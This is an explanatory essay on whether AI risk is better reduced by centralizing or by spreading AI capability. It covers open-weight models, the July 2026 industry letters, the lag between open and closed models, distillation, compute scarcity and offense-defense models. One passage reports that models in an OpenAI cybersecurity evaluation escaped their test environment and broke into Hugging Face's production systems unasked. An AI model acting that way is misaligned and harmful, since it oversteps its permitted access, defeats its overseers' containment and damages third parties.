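# What divides centralizing and decentralizing approaches to AI risk governance

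## What are people disagreeing about when they argue over centralizing AI?

Centralizing approaches to reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would let a common authority limit who may build, hold or release the most capable systems. Decentralizing approaches would spread capability, access and decision-making power so that no actor can dominate the rest. Supporters of both usually agree that the technology is dangerous, but they disagree about where most of the danger lies. They therefore disagree about whether having only a few supervised developers would make the world safer or mainly make a few people very powerful.

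The argument mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Few organizations can build one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States are among them, and Moonshot AI in China has come close enough to alarm US officials. The argument also concerns what developers do with a model after training it. A language model is an enormous collection of numbers, called weights, which an algorithm adjusts until the model can predict and generate text (Scientific American, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers and let customers use the models through an app. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can download, run and modify the model.

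### Who builds, who has access and who makes the rules

"Centralized" has at least three meanings in this debate, and people often switch between them. It can describe how many actors build frontier models, who may use or download those models, or who makes the rules that developers must follow.

Calls to "democratize" AI are ambiguous in the same way. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings: letting more people use AI, help develop it, share in its profits, or help govern it. These goals sometimes conflict, and the paper warns against treating democratization as only a matter of accessibility.

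The number of organizations building frontier AI can fall while access to it stays wide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a strongly centralizing plan, in which a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies could eventually absorb the remaining frontier projects and receive the most advanced chips first. The paper concedes that this would concentrate power, taking the field from perhaps four projects to perhaps one. But *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organization Forethought, considers a design in which one project trains the models and many companies fine-tune them and compete to sell access. Forethought thought this a weaker protection than real competition, since it would rest on a policy that someone could later reverse. A single developer could widen access further by publishing its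 models' weights for anyone to download.

Many companies can also build AI under a single rule-maker. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed such an arrangement on July 14, 2026, as Axios reported in *AI's manifesto war* (2026). His "Frontier AI Standards Body" would be funded by the industry, answer to the federal government and test models before release, but the plan doesn't require reducing the number of companies.

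Access to AI models can also shrink without a change in who develops them. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the US government began restricting individual frontier models in mid-2026. Export controls made Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable for several weeks, and officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 forced OpenAI to postpone its full release and offer the model in restricted tiers. The same companies kept building models. So a person can consistently want many developers, free downloads of weaker models and one strict regulator, and it isn't obvious whether to call that person a centralizer.

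### The dangers, and what makes a belief a crux

"Misuse by many" is harm that individuals or small groups do with AI from outside the institutions that govern it. The standard examples are a criminal group using a model to break into computer systems and a terrorist using one to make a biological weapon.

One risk is that the few governments, companies or leaders who control powerful AI will use it to harm others, including by seizing power. Forethought worries that a single Western project could make this more likely. A project without rivals could more easily keep its best systems to itself, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly built a system to serve one faction.

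Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. OpenAI disclosed an example on July 21, 2026. During a cybersecurity evaluation, its models escaped a closed test environment, reached the open internet and, without being asked to, broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others to download.

Most people in the debate take all three dangers seriously. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, put versions of all three among the main risks of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). But a remedy for one danger can make another worse. Keeping a model away from the public makes it harder for a lone attacker to use, but it also gives whoever holds the model a larger advantage over everyone else.

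Given that much common ground, it helps to ask which beliefs divide the two positions. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change the person's position. The idea comes from a technique in the handbook of the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization that teaches reasoning skills. Sabien's *Double Crux* gives the example of someone who supports school dress codes because they think dress codes reduce distraction and weaken social divisions among pupils. Good evidence that dress codes do neither should lead that person to drop the position or discover another reason they hadn't stated. Two people have a double crux when they disagree about an underlying statement and either of them might change sides on the main question if they learned they were wrong about it. Sabien presents the method as tentative and notes that it had not yet been formally studied.

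Many of the reasons people give in public are not cruxes in this sense. A chip maker might argue that open models help cyber defenders, and keep supporting open models despite contrary evidence, because every additional model sells more chips. A lab that sells access to closed models might likewise keep warning about open ones despite contrary evidence. Their arguments may still be correct, but refuting them might not change the positions of the people who make them.

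### The exchange of July 2026

Much of the industry's leadership argued the matter in public in the summer of 2026, through three documents that appeared within five days.

Kimi K3 set off the argument over open weights. Moonshot AI released the model on July 16 and planned to publish its weights on July 27. It beat the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding, at roughly 40% lower cost, as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But British and American government testers found it significantly worse at hacking than other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

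Some US officials wanted to act anyway. In 2025, parts of the administration had tried to impose de facto bans on foreign open models, for instance by adding Chinese labs to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would cut off American access without a license. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation had stopped them. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) described those efforts as reviving after Kimi. Officials also accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, which passes on capability at lower cost. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that did this covertly and on an industrial scale. On July 22, a group of 179 start-ups wrote to the administration to oppose a ban, as TechCentral.ie reported in *US v China*.

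The larger companies followed on July 24 with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 others signed on the first day. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* noted that OpenAI, Google, Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic had not signed. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which signed for xAI, joined within days. By August 3, more than 270 companies and organizations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

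The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without training their own, keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few hands, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defend ordinary distillation and want narrow legal remedies for unlawful distillation. They also acknowledge that developers can't control the weights after release, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that the letter doesn't mention China or Moonshot.

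Amodei replied on July 27 with a statement for Anthropic, *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for permanent military superiority or for repression at home. This fear applies whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret. His secondary fear is of cyberattacks, biological attacks and misalignment. He thinks open weights carry more of this risk, because developers can hardly monitor their use or apply guardrails to them, and nobody can withdraw them. But he argued that banning American businesses from using them would not help, since legitimate American businesses are seldom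 the ones likely to misuse a model.

He asked instead for tighter controls on selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Axios described the dispute as one between people who fear concentrated control, such as Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and people who fear that capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them, such as Amodei. That roughly describes the policies each side favors, but Amodei and the signatories of the letter both want to stop somebody from holding too much power. The danger Amodei ranks first is abuse by few, with a foreign state as the abuser, while the signatories worry about a handful of companies at home.

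Some people doubted the reply. One anonymous source close to the administration told Axios that leading labs or their allies had come to officials every three to five months with an idea for banning open models. The source did not name the labs, so this does not contradict Anthropic's denial, though it explains some of the suspicion. The blogger Scott Alexander raised a more substantive difficulty in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so approval of open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" may soon cover few of the best ones. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails its safety tests. If its developer may not publish it, then his position restricts some open models without banning the category.

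Much of this matches commercial interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observed that a company's source of revenue helps predict its stance. Nvidia benefits from every model that runs on its chips, while OpenAI and Anthropic make their money from models that only they can run. OpenAI's signature doesn't fit that pattern well. In *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter written from the safety side, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI signed because it gave up nothing by doing so.

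The third document, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is a short statement by employees of frontier AI companies, released on July 28. It attracted 1,134 signatures on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026), and the total later reached 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it as companies. The signers worry that AI may soon automate AI research itself, so that capabilities advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. In June, Anthropic had disclosed that its model Claude now wrote more than 80% of the company's code (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed a week before the statement, had made loss of control look much less hypothetical.

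The statement's only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." The signers do not call for a pause, but they want the option of slowing down later. They say that no company or country can slow down alone, because competitors would carry on.

The statement implies centralized rules, since slowing all frontier development requires some authority or agreement that binds every developer. It doesn't mention open weights, so it leaves open who may download which models. OpenAI could therefore back both the letter and the statement within a few days without contradicting itself.

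In early August, the White House settled on a framework that lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release and states that it does not restrict open models after release, Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Amodei instead called for slower gains in capability, starting with outside evaluators inside every frontier company, in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026).

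### Where the letter and Anthropic's reply part

The letter and the reply have more in common than the quarrel around them suggested. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access to the AI economy, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses. He and the signatories oppose a blanket ban, want targeted legal remedies for illegitimate distillation, and acknowledge that a developer loses control of the weights after release. Their remaining disagreement is largely about two factual claims.

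One disagreement is over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. The signatories, reasoning from cybersecurity, argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and answer the attacks. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, commercial closed models refused on security grounds to analyze the logs of the attack, so the company turned to open models that it could run itself. Amodei, reasoning from biology, thinks access is at least as likely to favor attackers. A sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defense would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American program to accelerate Covid-19 vaccines.

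These examples are compatible, because access could favor defenders in software, where a fix can reach millions of machines quickly, and attackers in biology, where fixes can't spread as fast. Developers can also give defenders a strong model without giving it to everyone. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, as The Next Web described, offers vetted organizations early use of the company's cyber models without handing over the weights.

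The other claim is that open models make safeguards easier to develop. The signatories compare them to open-source software, where many independent readers find and fix flaws, and add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Amodei denies that openness "necessarily" has this effect, though the signatories do not use that word. They say outright that open weights let many researchers and developers find vulnerabilities and devise safeguards, but only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. Mowshowitz goes further than Amodei, arguing that the comparison with software mostly fails because anyone who downloads a model can remove its restrictions.

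Part of this disagreement may be over what "safeguard" means. Researchers who can inspect the weights may well find a weakness sooner and design a better protection against it, but they cannot make everyone who has already downloaded the model adopt it. Openness might therefore speed up the discovery of safeguards but weaken their enforcement. Which effect matters more will depend on whether the main concern is careless users or determined attackers. Amodei himself mentions research into training methods that could make open models safer, and wants tests to decide the matter.

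Even full agreement on both claims would leave a good deal unsettled:

- Can anyone keep frontier capability in a few hands for long, when open models follow some months behind, and does publishing weights actually spread power?
- Does wider access help attackers or defenders more, and in which fields?
- Is misuse by many people worse than abuse of power by a few?
- Which is harder to reverse, the release of a dangerous model or the rise of a power that nobody can remove?
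- If AI speeds up its own development, will rivals and outsiders still be able to check the leading developer?
- Does the risk of misalignment favor central control, or does it make a single controlling system more dangerous?
- Who deserves enough trust to hold or supervise the most powerful systems?
- Would people who agreed on all the facts still disagree, because they value liberty, security and equality differently?

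## Can powerful AI be kept in a few hands, and does open access spread power?

Evidence from 2026 raises problems for both approaches. A centralizing policy works only if the capabilities it restricts stay restricted, but open-weight models reach the abilities of the best closed models within months. For decentralization to work, the people who receive a model must become harder to dominate, but a few companies own most of the computing power for training frontier models or running them in large numbers.

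### How far open models trail closed ones

Recent estimates suggest that capabilities reach open-weight models about two to ten months after they appear at the frontier. The estimates vary partly because researchers define this lag differently.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) uses the simplest method, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well as the open model on a combined index of AI tests. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. The lag grows daily until a better open model appears, so by December 3 the lags were 93 and 177 days.

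A lag in days doesn't measure how far the leader has advanced since. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 on the index against Kimi's 337, five days after the Kimi weights came out. That release did not change Kimi's lag in days.

The research organization Epoch AI averages the gap over time instead. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, its researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher than the closed model's. Epoch's previous study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found a gap of three months. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a still earlier Epoch report that found a gap of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. It's hard to infer a trend from these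 figures because the methods changed between studies.

Open models probably lag closed ones by more than four months. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months where the test data are public, but eight to ten months where they are private. Epoch suggests that developers of open models may tune them harder to the public tests. Closed labs also withhold some of their most capable models, which no public index can include.

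For containment, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports Epoch's October 2026 estimate that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in hacking, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The British government's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In May, Amodei had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented it as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But Epoch's October estimate still falls within Amodei's range.

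A few months may give defenders time to prepare, but it is far too short for a policy meant to keep a capability from the public permanently. But all of these measurements come from a period when labs could publish their weights mostly as they liked. How long a strict rule would contain a capability depends on the ways it can leave the leading labs without their consent.

### How capability leaks

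Distillation requires only access to a model's answers, which the copier collects in very large numbers as training data. The copier avoids much of what the original developer spent on experiments to find out how to get good answers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's analysis, argues that this mainly shortens the expensive last stretch between a good model and a nearly frontier one. It attributes the Chinese lead in open models only partly to distillation, since Chinese labs also have excellent researchers and strong models of their own to start from.

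Amodei similarly wrote in his July statement for Anthropic that distillation can bring Chinese labs within a few months of the American frontier but can't make them equal or superior to it. If so, the copiers depend on the leaders continuing to sell access. A lab could prevent distillation of its best model by keeping it entirely private, but it would lose the revenue from selling access, and outsiders would know less about what the model could do. Sequoia expects enforcement to make large-scale distillation slower and more expensive, but not to end it where a state supports it.

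Capability also spreads because it gets cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch study which found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, the company's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

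The cost of matching a score falls about 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, but two years later the rate is down to 4.7-fold. The table shows the later cost of a hypothetical capability that costs $100 million today, at the average rate and at the slower one.

| Time from now | Falling 13-fold a year | Falling 4.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $100 million | $100 million |
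| One year | $7.7 million | $21 million |
| Two years | $590,000 | $4.5 million |
| Three years | $46,000 | $960,000 |

Only a government or a large company could pay for the capability today. If the price falls at the average rate, a well-funded start-up could pay after one year, and a small firm or a university laboratory after two. After three years the capability would cost about as much as a new car, and many individuals could buy it. At the slower rate, it would take about five years to get that cheap.

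This arithmetic is only illustrative for training, because the Epoch study measured the cost of reaching a benchmark score with an existing model. The cost of training such a model may fall at a different rate. Somebody also has to build the cheaper model first, and Luna came from a frontier lab, which can sell an old ability at a low price and still refuse customers. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, even takes the falling cost as a reason to think that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own models keep getting cheaper to run.

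Still, there are signs that followers can train comparable models with much less computation than leaders. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many, to train Kimi K2.5, which came out less than six months later. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. However, Epoch labels the GPT-5 computation figure speculative, and the comparison can't show how much of the reduction came from better algorithms and how much from distillation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

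Theft would be faster than any of this, because a thief who copied the weight file would have the finished model immediately. There is little public evidence of such theft, however. Amodei quotes Vice President JD Vance's 2025 warning that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes, but Vance didn't identify any stolen frontier weights in that remark. A state that did steal a model would have good reason to keep it secret. If it did, the theft would add one more powerful holder without giving the public anything.

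Finally, developers might learn to train large models without the huge data centers that make frontier training easy to notice. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two versions in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*. In distributed training, one organization coordinates several distant data centers, while in decentralized training, many contributors pool their computers and nobody is in charge. Both use a similar technique, in which each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data and the sites merge their changes from time to time. Newer algorithms cut the communication needed between sites by a factor of up to 500, so ordinary internet connections can be enough. The sites training one such model, INTELLECT-1, synchronized only once every 38 minutes.

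By mid-2025, start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. These models performed worse than conventionally trained models of the same size, and every project still relied on some central coordination. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest computing companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any improvement the decentralized projects discover. Evasion may be a more immediate problem for regulators. Some rules apply only to training runs above a certain amount of computation, and a developer could split a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees the total.

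### What the shortage of chips still prevents

Chips can't be copied the way files can. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. The largest training runs of 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined.

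Amodei supports chip controls because he thinks China can't overtake the United States without American chips, given that more computation has reliably produced better models. But the US government has restricted exports of the most powerful chips and of chipmaking equipment since October 2022 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*), and Chinese labs have since built the best open models in the world. The newsletter Interconnects described Moonshot, a Chinese lab, as going "toe to toe" with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources.

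These facts are compatible if the controls have kept Chinese labs from taking the lead. It's hard to know how much effect the controls have had, since nobody can observe what Chinese labs would have done with unlimited chips, and Amodei himself says smuggling is rampant.

Chip scarcity seems to protect a leader's advantage more than it keeps others from gaining any particular skill. A leader with ten times the computing power can stay ahead while everyone's costs fall. But the risk that somebody will design a pandemic virus or break into a widely used browser depends on the cost of that one ability, which falls no matter who leads. Epoch found that GLM 5.3, in an offline test environment, could build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, so an attacker doesn't need a data center.

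### What weights are worth without computers

A model with a trillion parameters needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte per parameter, many times what a home graphics card holds. Someone who downloads one of the largest open models will usually have to rent a machine to run it, or use a smaller model.

People who have a model's weights can use it in private, modify it, and keep it when its developer changes the terms or goes out of business. Astral Codex Ten calls open weights the only way an AI can truly be its user's property, and suggests that this could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs". The same essay concedes that people who have the weights can use a model but not improve on it, because progress takes enormous amounts of computation. In 2016, critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open had imagined that anyone holding a powerful system could become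 a frontier lab.

That is a little too strong, because adapting a finished model is fairly cheap. Kryś and colleagues think this later stage of training is well suited to pooled computers. But building a successor from scratch takes computing power, many experiments and a lot of data, and developers of open models rarely share their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the description of its training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

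Much of the power that AI confers may also come from how many copies its owner can run. Suppose a cloud company can run a million copies of a model and a university can run a hundred. Publishing the weights gives both the same model, but the company can still run 10,000 times as many copies. If running costs then fall 13-fold, the company can run 13 million copies and the university 1,300, so the ratio stays the same. Kryś and colleagues argue more generally that releasing weights is not the same as spreading capability on a large scale, because running a model at scale takes specialized hardware that most people can't afford.

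Current investment supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Even so, demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. By November, Bogaart and colleagues estimated that new AI computing capacity was doubling every nine months. While capacity is this scarce, its owners can decide whom to serve first and at what price. An open model frees customers from relying on its developer but may leave them dependent on a cloud company. That could be one reason Microsoft and Amazon, which rent out computing power, signed the July letter in favor of open weights.

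### Rivals, bargaining power and exit

Defenders of open models can accept most of this and reply that people can limit what a company does to them without matching its computing power. Being able to leave may be enough. A customer with a usable alternative can refuse a price rise or a new restriction, and a supplier who knows this may not try to impose one.

Some evidence suggests that customers are choosing open-weight models. The chief executive of the software company Kong told Axios in July that use of open-weight models had surged over the previous quarter because the flagship models were too expensive. Mozilla's chief technology officer said cheaper models could handle many routine tasks at up to a fiftieth of the cost. In Mozilla's September report, the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a common index, at 60% of the price.

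Mozilla also describes people whom the market had ignored. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss consortium trained a national model and released its weights, data and code. Mozilla campaigns for open technology and presumably chose favorable examples, but they do show people getting things they couldn't have rented. They are weaker evidence that open models can restrain a frontier lab. The Swiss project also ran on public supercomputers, which supports the view that independence requires hardware.

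Some safety researchers accept the political argument too. In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk mostly about the dangers of such models, Casper says they "diffuse power and influence" and may be necessary to any good future with AI. Casper adds that nobody can reliably monitor or moderate their use centrally. That is a large part of their appeal to people who fear an overbearing government.

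The bargaining power that open models create depends on the task. Interconnects observes that open models bring enormous savings once they can do a job, but remain in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making more valuable jobs possible. A company that wants routine emails written can switch suppliers quickly, while one that needs the newest research ability may have no alternative for months. A lab that wanted to dominate others would presumably rely on its newest abilities.

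The ability to leave also depends on some lab continuing to publish weights. Moonshot could stop, and Alibaba already offers some Qwen models, including Qwen3-Max, only through an online service. Downloaded weights would keep working, but they would fall further behind newer models every month, and few users could train a replacement.

### What each side would have to show

Supporters of centralization need to say which capability they want to contain and for how long. Labs already delay a capability's spread by several months when they don't publish their weights. A delay of years would require governments to stop foreign labs from publishing equivalent models, suppress distillation and protect the weights from theft. As costs fell, the restrictions would also have to cover cheaper and more common hardware. Chip controls are probably the strongest tool, but they work best for preserving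 a national lead. Even Amodei's more modest proposal, mandatory testing before release, would by his account need to be global to be effective, with the Chinese Communist Party taking part. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons may be possible because it would also serve China's interests.

Supporters of decentralization need to show that people who receive weights can use them to constrain the strongest actors. Lower prices are some evidence of this, but it would be more convincing if several independent labs published models close to the frontier year after year, and if users had reliable access to enough computing power to run them. The July letter asks policymakers to widen access to computing power, so its signatories seem to recognize that weights are not enough. Public computing centers, or rules that stop cloud companies from refusing customers arbitrarily, might do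 more to balance power than releasing another model.

Both policies could also fail at the same time. A dangerous AI capability could become cheap enough for any small group to use while a handful of companies still own most of the world's computing power. Restricting publication would then leave the public exposed to misuse, and publishing would do little to weaken the companies' control.

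## Does wider access to powerful AI help attackers or defenders more?

Open models trail the most advanced models by months, so attackers and defenders both soon get most capabilities. The effect of wider access depends on which side uses them better. A model that finds software flaws can help a programmer fix them or a criminal exploit them. So far, defenders seem able to keep up where people maintain their software, but neglected systems are much more vulnerable. Biology probably favors attackers, because countermeasures take so long to make and distribute.

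### Why AI has no single offense-defense balance

The offense-defense balance is how much easier or cheaper a technology makes attacking than defending. The idea comes from the study of war, where scholars have often expressed it as a ratio of costs. If a state must spend $3 million to defeat a neighbor that spends $1 million on defense, the balance is 3:1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that any such balance applies only to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. A ratio for capturing territory therefore can't be used to assess password theft.

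Even within hacking, people use "offense-defense balance" to mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several, including the temptation to attack, the damage attacks do and the difficulty of carrying them out. AI could make attacks more frequent but less damaging. According to the paper, it may not be useful to ask which side the balance favors, since the goal is to push it toward defense either way. That is reasonable for someone who funds security tools, but someone deciding whether to publish a model needs to know which side it favors.

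The essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* objects that technologies have no built-in balance between offense and defense. Missile defenses, for example, can be very destabilizing, presumably because a country that can block retaliation has less reason not to strike first. The essay argues that strategy and geopolitics usually matter more than the technology, though it makes a partial exception for AI and especially biotechnology.

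The effect of openness also varies by field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) describes the legal scholar Peter Swire's comparison of software with land mines. Publishing a program's code tends to help defenders, because flaws in software are hard to keep secret and programmers who learn of a flaw can fix it. An army doesn't publish the location of its land mines, because outsiders have little to teach it. Publishing an AI model's weights fits neither case neatly, since it gives everyone a tool for finding flaws in other people's systems.

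### How the balance can shift as both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe asked what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both increase their efforts. One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the people responsible for fixing them do not. Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker makes enough effort to find A of them and the defender enough to find D, and each searches at random. The expected number of zero-days is then:

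min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The attacker finds min(N, A) flaws, and the rest of the formula gives the share of them that the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero-days. If each finds five, the number rises to 2.5. If each finds nine, it drops back to 0.9, and if each finds all ten, it falls to zero.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. When neither side searches much, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching mostly helps the attacker find flaws the defender has missed. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly all the flaws, which leaves the attacker few to exploit.

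Garfinkel and Dafoe see the same pattern in ground invasions. An attacker can concentrate its troops where the defender's line is thin, as Germany did in 1940 by going around the Maginot Line, French fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border. But a front has a limited length, and only so many troops can fight usefully at any one point, so a large enough army can strongly defend every point. By a common rule of thumb, the attacker then needs three times as many troops as the defender at one place to break through. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces in 1944, Germany could have defended all the plausible landing sites in France more comfortably.

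Missile attacks on a ship probably don't follow this pattern. If the defender fires two interceptors at each missile, and each interceptor has a 50% chance of destroying it, a quarter of the missiles get through on average. That is about 2.5 missiles if the attacker fires ten, and about 25 if both sides fire ten times as many. The defender would have to surround the ship with interceptors to stop them all, but the interceptors would get in each other's way. Defensive drones might do better against a swarm of attacking drones, because they can hover, coordinate and destroy several attackers in turn.

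In these models, the defender benefits from escalation only if it can eventually protect every point of attack and full protection at a point nearly always works. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens to future work.

Garfinkel and Dafoe also discussed automated tools for finding software flaws. Better tools have the same effect as more effort by both sides, so they should help attackers at first and defenders later. But defenders could gain sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, since attackers would then find fewer flaws that defenders had missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe judged the short-term effect ambiguous.

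The model optimistically treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it. It also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws in the meantime, although programmers keep writing new code. More capable tools also don't help a defender who never uses them. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which studies organizations that lag in adopting technology, stresses that defenders' eventual advantage depends on companies investing in defense.

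The formula also helps show what people disagree about in debates over access. The table applies it to a program with ten flaws under different policies, using invented numbers for the flaws found.

| Policy | Flaws attackers find | Flaws defenders find | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets the new model | 2 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Everyone gets it and uses it equally well | 6 | 6 | 2.4 |
| Everyone gets it and defenders use it better | 6 | 9 | 0.6 |
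| Only a few vetted defenders get it | 2 | 6 | 0.8 |
| All defenders get it and no attackers do | 2 | 9 | 0.2 |

Giving a model only to defenders is the best policy for security if all of them get it. In practice, a vetting program will miss many of the people who maintain software, and some attackers will get a comparable model anyway. The case for open access is therefore stronger where defenders are numerous and hard to identify in advance than where a few known organizations do most of the defending.

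### Whether defenders have enough time

A restriction can still help if it gives defenders a head start. Suppose attackers obtain a capability L months after defenders do, and defenders need P months to deploy protection against it. Defenders are then exposed for P − L months, or not at all if L is at least P.

The table uses a six-month lag, close to recent estimates for hacking, and shows what happens if a restriction doubles it. The values of P are only illustrative.

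| What needs protection | P | Exposed period if L is 6 months | Exposed period if L is 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates automatically | 2 weeks | None | None |
| A neglected server that someone updates every 18 months | 18 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| People who need a new vaccine, at emergency speed | 24 months | 18 months | 12 months |
| People who need a vaccine, at a slower pace | 48 months | 42 months | 36 months |

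A six-month head start gives defenders plenty of time to protect software that updates itself, so restricting access for longer would gain nothing for such software. In biology, even a year's head start would leave a long period of exposure. Deploying protection a month sooner would shorten that period as much as delaying wider access by another month, without denying anyone access.

Defenders' head start may be shorter than the lag between closed and open models. An attacker who gets around a closed model's safeguards doesn't have to wait for an open one, and a state that secretly trains its own model may be ahead of the defenders. Scientists also can't begin making a specific vaccine for a new pathogen until they know what the pathogen is. If they first learn that from an attack, the head start doesn't help with that vaccine, and people remain exposed for all of P.

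In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period before an AI capability spreads an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do with it and can prepare. She is responding to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models from malicious actors by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards.

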